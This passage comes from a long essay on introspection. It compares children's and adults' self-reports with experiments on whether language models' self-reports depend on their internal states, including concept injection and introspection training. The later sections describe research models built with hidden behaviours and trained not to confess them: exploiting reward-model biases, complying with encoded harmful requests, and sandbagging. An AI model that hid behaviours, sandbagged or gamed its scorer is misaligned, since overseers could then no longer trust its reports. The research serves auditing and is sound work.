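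Children's everyday speech provides similar evidence. Sobel reports that Paul Harris, Bei Yang and Yixin Cui found in 2017 that two- and three-year-olds were more likely to say "I don't know" than to tell someone else "You don't know". They were also more likely to ask whether another person knew something than whether they knew it themselves. Children may sometimes say "I don't know" only to decline to answer. They also signal ignorance before they can put it into words. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study of 64 American children in which a fifth had turned up their palms to show that they didn't know something by 22 months. The children began to say "I don't know" between 22 and 26 months. As in Wittgenstein's example of pain, the words may at first replace a gesture without expressing a judgement about oneself.

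Young children have more trouble reporting their ignorance when they know part of the answer. If they see three toys and know that one of them is in a box, many claim to know which one. *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* (Kim, Paulus and colleagues, 2016) found that three- and four-year-olds took their ignorance into account when deciding whether to tell someone what was in a box, but overstated their knowledge when researchers asked about it directly.

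Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, gave children a reason to be accurate. A partner had to name a hidden toy animal to win a sticker, and asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" Three-year-olds admitted that they didn't know on 81% of trials when they could see only a blurred shape, but on only 2% when they could see the animal clearly. With no window to look through, they admitted it on 63% of trials. About nine in ten of these admissions came in answer to the first question, so the children were not just changing their answer when asked again.

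The researchers wanted to show that people first use self-reports to help each other. This would fit Sellars's account, in which people learn to describe their thoughts aloud before they do so silently. But three-year-olds still admitted their ignorance on 45% of trials when they had no partner to help and the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked the question, compared with 22% and 30% in earlier studies. The rate with a partner was 63%, but the difference between 63% and 45% was not statistically reliable, so having a partner may not be what helped the children admit their ignorance.

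These studies concern what children know now, which brings them closer to Sellars's claim than the candy box task. But his claim is about reporting thoughts, and not knowing something isn't a thought. A child can learn that she doesn't know by trying to name the animal and noticing that no answer comes to mind. This would also explain why partial knowledge misleads her, since "lion" may come to mind just because the lion was one of the three animals.

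### Whether children notice that they are thinking

In studies published in 1995, John Flavell and colleagues asked five-year-olds to think silently about which room they kept their toothbrush in. When the researchers asked about their thoughts a moment later, many children said either that they had not been thinking or that they had been thinking about something unrelated to toothbrushes or bathrooms. Gonzales notes that children cannot reliably describe this kind of ongoing thinking until middle childhood.

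This evidence comes closest to Sellars's claim of all the evidence from children, because it concerns a particular thought that has only just occurred. The children could find the answer, so they presumably had the thought, but they had trouble reporting it. This would be expected if people have to learn to report their thoughts. It is harder to reconcile with an inborn monitor that works from an early age, although Nichols and Stich proposed their monitor mainly for beliefs and desires, and say that something has to activate it.

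The children may also have misunderstood the question. A five-year-old may suppose that "thinking" means frowning over something difficult, and that remembering where her toothbrush is doesn't count. Researchers could test this by teaching her how adults use the word and then asking again. If she could then report her thoughts at once, she would have lacked only the adult meaning of the word.

### False reasons for choices

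In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described several experiments in which adults were wrong about why they had done something. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them. Nichols and Stich describe another experiment, in which researchers gave people a dummy pill and told them it would cause palpitations and irregular breathing. These people put up with stronger electric shocks, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt, but most denied that the pill had made any difference.

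Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess what would influence people in such experiments. The outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' explanations, even though the participants had made the choices themselves. This suggests that the participants were applying common beliefs about why people do things. Their explanations were confabulations, false accounts that they had made up without knowing it.

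Nichols and Stich reply that people in these experiments go wrong in reasoning about their mental states, not in detecting them. A shopper may be wrong that she chose a pair for its fine knit and still be right that she was thinking about the knit. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when someone tells them what is in a drawer and they say they saw it. In both cases, the person has to say where a state came from or what it led to. Sellars's story gives no reason to expect people to be good at this, since Jones trains Dick to say what he is thinking, not what caused the thought.

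Carruthers uses a case that comes closer to a report of a present state of mind. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. He showed the word "walk" to the right half of one patient's brain. The patient got up, and when Gazzaniga asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The left half of his brain, which produced the speech, had not received the instruction. The patient was describing what he intended at that moment, with no sense that he was guessing.

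This shows that people can interpret their own behaviour without noticing it. It doesn't show that they usually know their intentions this way, because the surgery had removed one of the routes by which an intention could have led directly to a report. People who still have that route may not need to rely on interpretation.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment in which they asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then handed them the chosen picture and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other picture. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), participants pointed out the swap at the time on only 13% of these trials. On most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they had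 not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and have since found it with voices, tastes, smells and moral opinions.

The result counts against the view that people know why they made a choice a few seconds ago. It is weaker evidence about whether they know what they are thinking as they look at the wrong face. A man who praises a feature of that face may be accurately reporting what he likes about it now, and be wrong only in thinking that he chose the picture for that feature. He may also have trusted his eyes over his memory, since people don't expect a photograph to change in someone's hands.

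Grassi and colleagues suspected that many participants notice the swap and say nothing. They tested 64 people on a computer, so there was no sleight of hand. In the first of two experiments, participants saw 30 pairs of photographs and chose the more beautiful picture in each. On eight trials, the computer then showed the rejected picture for five seconds and asked participants to explain their choice. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to identify the trials where it had happened. They also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

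Participants often later picked out swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap. The researchers conclude that people in these experiments mostly notice the change but hesitate to say so. The results also depended strongly on how different the two pictures were.

If that is right, many apparent confabulations were not sincere, and choice blindness gives Carruthers less support. But participants identified the swaps only after they had learned about the trick, so some may have looked for pictures they didn't like instead of remembering that they had noticed something. A wider pupil shows that the brain registered a mismatch, which it may do without the person knowing. The first experiment also had only 11 participants with usable pupil data for swaps they never identified, so it provides little evidence about people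 who might really have been blind to their choice.

### Sampling thoughts as they happen

Since the 1970s, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt has tried to record thoughts before people forget or explain them. His participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer later helps them separate this from what they assume they must have experienced. In a 2008 study of 30 students, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found inner speech in about a quarter of the sampled moments. In about a fifth, students said they had been thinking something definite without words or images.

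Brain scans provide some independent evidence that such reports are accurate. In 2016, Hurlburt and colleagues asked each of five people about 36 moments of their experience in a brain scanner. A brain area that processes sound was more active at moments when people said they had been speaking inwardly. Kalina Christoff and colleagues had earlier scanned people during a dull task and occasionally asked whether their minds had wandered. Brain areas that are usually active at rest were more active just before people said their minds had wandered.

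These studies support fairly coarse reports, such as whether someone was speaking inwardly or paying attention. They don't rule out that a person who says she was thinking about rain was really thinking about her sister. Studies of problem-solving come closer to testing reports of what someone was thinking. Nichols and Stich cite Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's work as evidence that people who sit quietly can describe their thoughts accurately. Suppose a man multiplies 36 by 24 in his head and says that he went through 144 and 720, which add up to the right answer, 864. If he instead answers 854 and says that he went through 144 and 710, his report explains his mistake, which is good evidence that he really had those thoughts.

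Carruthers can accept nearly all of this, since a man who hears himself say "144" inwardly has little left to interpret. Thoughts without words or images are harder for him to explain, because they provide no inner speech or imagery to interpret. He replies that people may infer such thoughts, without noticing, from what they are doing and where they are. Researchers could test this by describing the situation to strangers and asking them to guess the thought. If the strangers did much worse than the participants, and the participants' reports were true, the participants would need some other source of evidence. But researchers have no independent record of these thoughts to compare with the reports.

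The evidence varies a good deal with what people have to report:

| What people report | How well they do | Is it a thought they are having now? |
|---|---|---|
| A belief they have given up | Badly at three, better from four | No |
| Whether they know something | Often well at three, less well with partial knowledge | No, but it is a present state |
| Why they chose something | Often badly, even as adults | No |
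| Which picture they just chose | Disputed | No |
| What they were thinking a moment ago | Badly at five | Nearly |
| Inner speech at a random moment | Fairly well as adults | Often |

People make these mistakes most often when they have to remember or explain a mental state. The mistakes refute the view, which Sellars also rejected, that people are infallible about their own minds. But they do not show how an adult knows what she is thinking now, because she could get the right answer through a learned link, an inborn monitor or a quick interpretation of inner speech.

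### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what someone was thinking without relying on what they said. They could record children's brain activity while the children looked at pictures of animals and of beaches, and train a computer to tell the two apart. The children would then hear a story about each and lie still while their minds wandered. At random moments when the recording showed that a child was thinking about animals or beaches, a researcher would ask what she was thinking about. She would be lying still in the same room whichever it was, so she could not work out the answer from her behaviour or surroundings.

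The researchers would work with children who were still bad at reporting their thoughts. They would teach one group what adults mean by "thinking about" something, using only examples of other people. A second group would get the same lessons and then practise reporting their own thoughts, receiving approval when their reports matched the recording. A third would practise for as long but receive approval at random, to check whether practice alone explained any improvement.

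Later, all the children would repeat a nonsense syllable and watch a shifting pattern while they answered. These tasks are meant to keep inner speech and images from telling them what they were thinking. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| If children know their thoughts through | After lessons about other people | After accurate approval | With inner speech and images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
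| A direct link that training creates | Close to guessing | Much better | Still accurate after training |
| An inborn monitor | Accurate | Little further improvement | Still accurate |
| Rapid self-interpretation | Accurate if they have inner speech or images to interpret | Perhaps somewhat better | Close to guessing |

Rosenthal's version of the learned link would be harder to distinguish from a monitor, because it requires no special training and the lessons alone might be enough for a child to report her thoughts. Timing could help, because a child should need practice to form a habit of exchanging "It's raining" for "I think it's raining", whereas a monitor should let her report her thoughts as soon as she understood the question.

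The last part of the experiment also needs care, because repeating a syllable may prevent a thought rather than hide it. If a child thinks about the beach by talking to herself, repeating the syllable may stop her from thinking about it. Her mistakes would support Carruthers only if the recording showed that she was still having the thought when she made them.

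## Whether language models' self-reports depend on their internal states

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. That writing is full of people describing their own minds. A model can therefore produce "I was just thinking about the sea" where a person would say it, whether or not anything in the model at that moment has to do with the sea.

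In Sellars's story, Dick learned Jones's theory first and could report his thoughts directly only after further training. A language model has learned the theory along with many reports by people who have had that training, and it can imitate those reports without having had the training itself. It may therefore use mental words skilfully even though no internal state controls when it applies them to itself, which is the reverse of the worry about the parrot.

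Researchers can test whether a language model's self-report depends on its internal state by changing that state, keeping the text the model receives exactly the same, and seeing whether the report changes. Keeping the text the same rules it out as the cause of any change, and the trainers hid Dick's symptoms from him for a similar reason. Unlike the trainers, researchers can set the internal state themselves, so they don't have to infer it from symptoms. This test is better than relying on conversation alone, because a made-up self-description reads just like a real one. It is also better than checking whether the report is accurate. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to.

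### Four criteria for a self-report

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model. A model that writes several odd sentences about the sea, and then infers from them that something is wrong, does not meet this criterion.
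- Metacognitive representation: the description comes from an internal representation of the state, and is not just the state turned into words.

Dick's reports after his training would normally meet all four, with his meta-thought as the internal representation.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with an example. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because of the stimulation. The answer is true, grounded and internal, but nothing in the model represented its own state until the sentence was complete. Philosophers who hold that people voice their states instead of reporting them might accept this answer, but Sellars would not, and neither does Lindsey. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it detects an unexpected thought, because stimulation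 that pushes it towards saying "love" does not also push it towards saying "yes".

Grounding can also be harder to establish than it looks, since a report may be accurate because it follows some other signal that usually accompanies the state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "causal bypass" in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*.

### Concept injection

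A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey's method, concept injection, adds a known pattern to these numbers:

1. He asks the model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and records the activations at one layer just before the answer begins.
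2. He subtracts the average activations for other words. The remaining pattern, or vector, stands for what is particular to bread.
3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
4. He adds the vector at the same layer, starting just before he asks the question and continuing throughout the answer. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* the vector, the model carries on from *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength of the injection.
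5. He asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Another language model grades the answers. An answer succeeds only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and says yes before mentioning the concept. The required order keeps the tested model from working out the answer from its own words.

Lindsey tested 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models gave a false alarm. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did about equally well. Among the others, capability did not predict success well. Base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, gave many false alarms and did no better than chance.

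Most trials therefore failed. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denied that there was an injection, though the injected concept sometimes affected its wording. After an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, it wrote about the concept without answering the question, or produced nonsense. Detection also depended on how the task was introduced. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

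Lindsey found that injections did not make a model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no, which suggests they don't simply make it more likely to say yes to anything. He also told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it would not have to say yes to talk about an injected concept such as bread. It still succeeded on 18% of trials.

He also tested whether a model's answer about what it had meant to say depends on its earlier activations. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, it more often said that it had meant it, and it sometimes made up a reason. Injecting "bread" after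 the filled-in answer had no such effect. The model could give a false explanation, like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen, but its answer still depended on its activations before the word appeared.

### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 words in two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections and Llama between 4% and 32%. They named the right concept much less often, Qwen on at most 14% of trials and Llama on at most 13%.

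Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of these guesses were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If a model had partial access to the content of an injection, we would expect its mistakes to be related to that content, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is. On their account, the injected vector also makes the model more likely to mention the concept, and the model names it correctly when this effect is strong enough to displace "apple".

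Three further experiments support this account:

- When the researchers made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, naming improved more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gains were 18 percentage points for naming and 11 for detection.
- When they stopped the injection just before Qwen's answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
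- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Correct ones came later, after 43 words on average at one layer.

Content-agnostic detection resembles the vague sense of mental activity that Gopnik grants that people have. Neither would do much to help the woman at the bus stop tell what she was thinking about.

Even Qwen's yes answers may partly reflect a bias toward saying yes. Under injection at one setting, Qwen answered yes on 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. This bias appeared mainly when the question resembled the original one, so Lindsey's unrelated questions might have missed it. At some layers, however, Qwen said yes to the original question clearly more often than to any of the others,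 and Lederman and Mahowald base their claim of real detection on those layers.

### Whether the input alone would be enough

If Tom can predict Dick's reports from what everyone can see, Dick's accuracy is no evidence that he has private access to his thoughts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies this reasoning to experiments in which models predict facts about their own activations. In one experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activations each one produced in the model. They showed the model some of the sentences with their labels, and it then labelled new ones more accurately than chance.

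Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers did at least as well as the model. The researchers then derived labels from the activations that were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. A model that could inspect its activations could in principle have learned these labels too, but the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

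They found the same in a study of conflicting beliefs, in which a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for example by placing the Louvre in Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured the learned answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, and a classifier that saw only two of the names involved was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 48% and 57%. These results remove the reason for thinking that the models used their internal states, though they do not prove that the models ignored them.

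This objection doesn't apply to concept injection, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues raise a different objection. Lindsey's trials were either normal or tampered with, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model at length in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection on 49% of the gaslight trials, compared with 11% of trials with a real injection and none of the normal trials.

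The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "No intervention" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

These answers were not random, since Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after the obsessive prompt. But after a real injection, it named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection, and its accuracy varied greatly between concepts. With the other wording, its accuracy was close to chance. The other models that had passed the two-answer test also failed this one.

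This is good evidence that the models do not detect tampering as such. It is weaker evidence against the view that their reports depend on internal states. An obsessive prompt also changes the activations, so a model that reports something odd in response to one is right. A model can tell an injection from a strange prompt only if it knows where its state came from, and adults often misjudge where their own states came from too. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source.

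Their deeper objection concerns the criterion of metacognitive representation. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity in the network passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable, but it wouldn't represent the network's state as a state, just as Price's thermometer doesn't know that the room is warm. They conclude that accurate reports can't show that a network meets this criterion, and that researchers have to find out how the network produces the reports.

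### What happens inside the network

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the process in Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of components, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No". The gates are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many components in earlier layers, each sensitive to different kinds of change, and these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

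The researchers tested this by setting the gates' values directly. When they injected a concept but set the gates back to their normal values, detection fell from about 40% to 10%. When they gave the gates their suppressed values without injecting anything, the model reported an injection on up to 25% of trials. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming the concept, which depends largely on later layers. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming are separate.

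Macar and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which the ability appears, using published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage. The base version could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one, and neither could the version trained to imitate good answers. The ability appeared after training on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The pairs did not have to be about any particular subject, so nobody had rewarded the model for accurate reports of its own states, as Jones does with his pupils in Sellars's story. The ability seems to be a by-product of training for other purposes.

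In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the open question with one that can be scored without a judge. They give the model ten numbered words and add a vector at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with the number or "none", and only the first token is scored, so it has no earlier words of its own to go by. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B chose the right position 54% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary words, because the researchers had already selected concepts that worked well. False alarm rates varied greatly with the labels, and with shuffled digits Llama named a position on 87% of trials with no added vector.

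In each model, Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads that affect whether the model reports a position in the text. Attention heads are components that carry information between positions. One or two heads in a later layer help select which position the model reports. When the researchers gave the 32 heads the values from an injection at one word, and the later heads the values from an injection at another, the models named the second word on 38–40% of trials and the first on 3–5%. When the 32 heads were set to their normal values, the models often answered "none" even though the later heads still carried the position. Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, because the position does not pass straight into the answer. The result shows that the report has at least two stages, but that alone does not establish metacognitive representation, since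 a thermometer with an on–off switch also has two stages.

They also report that the models hardly ever answered correctly when injected with random patterns of the same size, and mostly answered "none", as they did without an injection. They conclude that the models do not detect just any anomaly. This is compatible with content-agnostic detection, since a smoke alarm may respond to smoke and not to steam without indicating what is burning.

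### Information that a model holds but does not report

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a model answers with what its activations contain. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations at the point where the answer begins. Early in the model's training, the probe was correct 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe was correct 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

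The model thus held the information long before it could report it, a possibility Sellars allowed for in Dick's case. A probe could also find the sentence in an untrained network with random weights, with 37% accuracy, which is better than chance. A disturbance leaves an easily readable trace simply because of how such networks pass information along. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that a model may learn to report the location of a disturbance without having broader access to its own workings.

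The result from Rubin and colleagues also complicates the claim that models ignore random patterns. Half of their injections were random, so the finished model must have located at least 79% of those to reach 89.6% overall. But their model was larger, each injection disturbed a whole sentence, and the model had to choose one of the nine sentences. The smaller models that Zou and colleagues tested could answer "none", and may have done so even when the injection left a trace. Accuracy also depends on where the injection is made, and it dropped to 38% when Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh.

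Other studies have found information about a model's internal state that its answers did not reflect. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether anything had changed in its processing. The model gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, but its stated confidence was lower after a change. Given a random pair of trials, one changed and one unchanged, confidence would identify the changed one about 65% of the time, while the yes-or-no answer would do no better than chance. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that an injected pattern associated with pain affected a model's behaviour, and that the model could be trained to name the pattern without error. Without that training, the model reported the pattern no more often than in matched controls, however it was asked, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

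Some of these failures to report come from training. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, the model detected 64% of injections instead of 11%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7%. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts, and this can evidently stop a model from reporting something it could otherwise detect, so a model's "no" is poor evidence that nothing has happened inside it.

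### Which reports depend on internal states

The answer differs from one kind of report to another:

| Report | Models | Does it depend on an internal state? |
|---|---|---|
| That there has been an injection | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemma 3 27B | Yes, but they miss many injections |
| Which concept it was | The same models | Yes, but perhaps only because the injection pushes the model to say the word |
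| Where in the text it was | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 3 32B | Yes, often accurately |
| Whether an earlier answer was intended | Mainly Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes, though the reasons may be invented |
| Whether a disturbance came from an injection or the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B | Not reliably |
| A label computed from the model's activations | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, among others | Not shown, because the input is enough |

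The reports in the first four rows meet the criterion of grounding, and the experiments on detection and location were also designed to ensure internality. None of these reports directly demonstrates metacognitive representation. The table does not include most of what a model says about itself in ordinary conversation. When Opus 4.1 correctly detected an injection, it often added that the thought felt intrusive or vivid, but Lindsey could verify only the detection and the name of the injected concept.

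The injected states are also simpler than the thoughts Sellars had in mind. The vector for "bread" has a topic, but it can't be true or false. The woman at the bus stop reports thinking that it is about to rain, which is different from just having rain on her mind. Lindsey leaves open whether researchers could inject whole propositions. If they could, they would then have to test whether a model can distinguish the thought that it will rain from the thought that it won't, since both are about rain.

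## Training language models to report on themselves, and when to trust the reports

Most of the models in the concept-injection experiments had not been trained to report their own states. Other researchers now train models to do this, much as Jones trained Dick. They establish a fact about a model by independent means, ask the model about it, and adjust the model to make the right answer more likely.

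### Predicting one's own answers

In an early case, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue a certain sentence. They found the right answer by having the model continue that sentence in a separate conversation. They trained each model on about 30,000 examples and tested it on new kinds of task, but still asked about properties it had seen in training, such as the second letter. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

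To see whether an outsider could do as well by studying the model's past answers, the researchers trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour, as if Tom had memorised thousands of Dick's remarks. They did this in both directions with Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
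| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was more capable overall than Llama, so general ability does not explain Llama's advantage in predicting itself. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o hardly improved at predicting Llama after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

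Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would put after "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". Similarly, Evans observed that people can find out what they think about a question by considering the question itself, and Dick already knew what he was disposed to say before he met Jones. Singh and colleagues accept that such a simulation would give a model privileged access, but they deny that the model would have to represent its own states as states.

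Simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict longer answers. When they had to predict the mood of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would back down when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The training did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues add that their tasks have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know how a model will answer a question can ask it that question.

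Later studies disagree about whether models can introspect without this training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that Binder's models needed the training to show strong signs of introspection. Its own tests take into account how similar two models are, since similar models should predict each other well. The survey reports that in these tests, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. But *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training, although the skill does not transfer easily between tasks.

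### Locating a disturbance

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small models to report a change in their own activations. The model reads ten numbered sentences while the researchers inject a concept into its activations at one of them, and then has to give that sentence's number. As in the kidney-virus training, the text the model reads doesn't reveal the answer.

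They chose this task after finding that yes-or-no questions were misleading. Injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say that it detected an injected thought, but also more inclined to say that the Moon is made of green cheese. Across different settings, the two effects were almost perfectly correlated (0.999). In an appendix, the researchers instead conclude from the same correlation that the yes answers show real sensitivity. Their main text is more convincing, because a model that detected injections would not also become more inclined to say yes about the Moon.

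Training improved the average accuracy of all three models on concepts that they had not seen in training. Guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

These averages cover many layers and injection strengths. At their best settings, the two larger models scored 100% before training, so training extended their existing ability to more settings. Llama 1B scored at most 15.4% at any setting before training and 100% at its best setting afterward. When the researchers trained it on random patterns instead of concepts, its average rose only to 14.9%.

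The evidence that the skill carries over to another task is weaker. Hahami and colleagues also asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, which the models had not been trained to answer. They highlight Llama 1B's rise from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would score 50%. The model picked the weaker injection more often before training, and afterwards it did about as well as chance on average. It reached 100% at its best setting, though, so it could make the comparison under some conditions.

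Hahami and colleagues leave open whether the trained models could report states that arise naturally, such as a conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt. The trace that Rubin and colleagues found in untrained networks suggests that the task is easier than it looks. Even after 256 further tokens of text, a simple classifier picked the altered sentence out of nine with 21.5% accuracy, compared with about 11% by chance. Training may therefore teach a model to report only this trace.

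### Describing learned behaviour

Developers often want to know what a model has learned to do, which may differ from what they meant to teach it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe such behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. They make several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B and train each one to behave in a known way, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context.
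2. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to any version. With the adapter attached, each version should describe its own behaviour when someone asks a general question about it.
3. Another language model grades the descriptions, and further training favours accurate ones over inaccurate ones.
4. They attach the adapter to new versions that have learned other behaviours in other ways.

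The hardest test used 56 models whose developers had given them hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

Even correct descriptions could miss the reason for a behaviour. One model had learned 52 habits that exploited biases in the system that scored its answers. It reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never reported trying to get high scores. The researchers also trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in code. With the adapter, seven of them revealed at least once that they would comply with harmful requests, but none mentioned the code. Nisbett and Wilson similarly found that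 people often misjudged the causes of their own choices.

The main weakness is false alarms. When attached to models without the behaviours it was trained on, the adapter often described those behaviours anyway. In one comparison, including models with harmless behaviours in the training mix reduced the detection of harmful ones from 40.5% to 25.6%. The adapter's output therefore seems to depend partly on which descriptions its training made likely, not only on the model being described.

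The adapter's results for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) show how much false alarms matter. Two models that sandbagged reported it in 33.0% of their answers, while comparable models that did not sandbag falsely reported it in 15.8%. If 100 out of 1,000 models sandbagged and someone asked each model once, about 33 of the 100 would report it, but so would about 142 of the other 900, so fewer than one in five reports would be true. Asking each model many times would help, since sandbagging models should report it about twice as often.

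Shenoy and colleagues think that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has, because even very small adapters work. In a smaller model, adding a single fixed pattern at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. The researchers do not claim that their method produces introspection in Binder's sense, which would require the reports to contain more than an outsider could work out from the training data. The model also has the skill only while the adapter is attached. Without it, the models with hidden behaviours go back to denying them, whereas Dick keeps his skill after Jones leaves.

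### Rewarding a form of words

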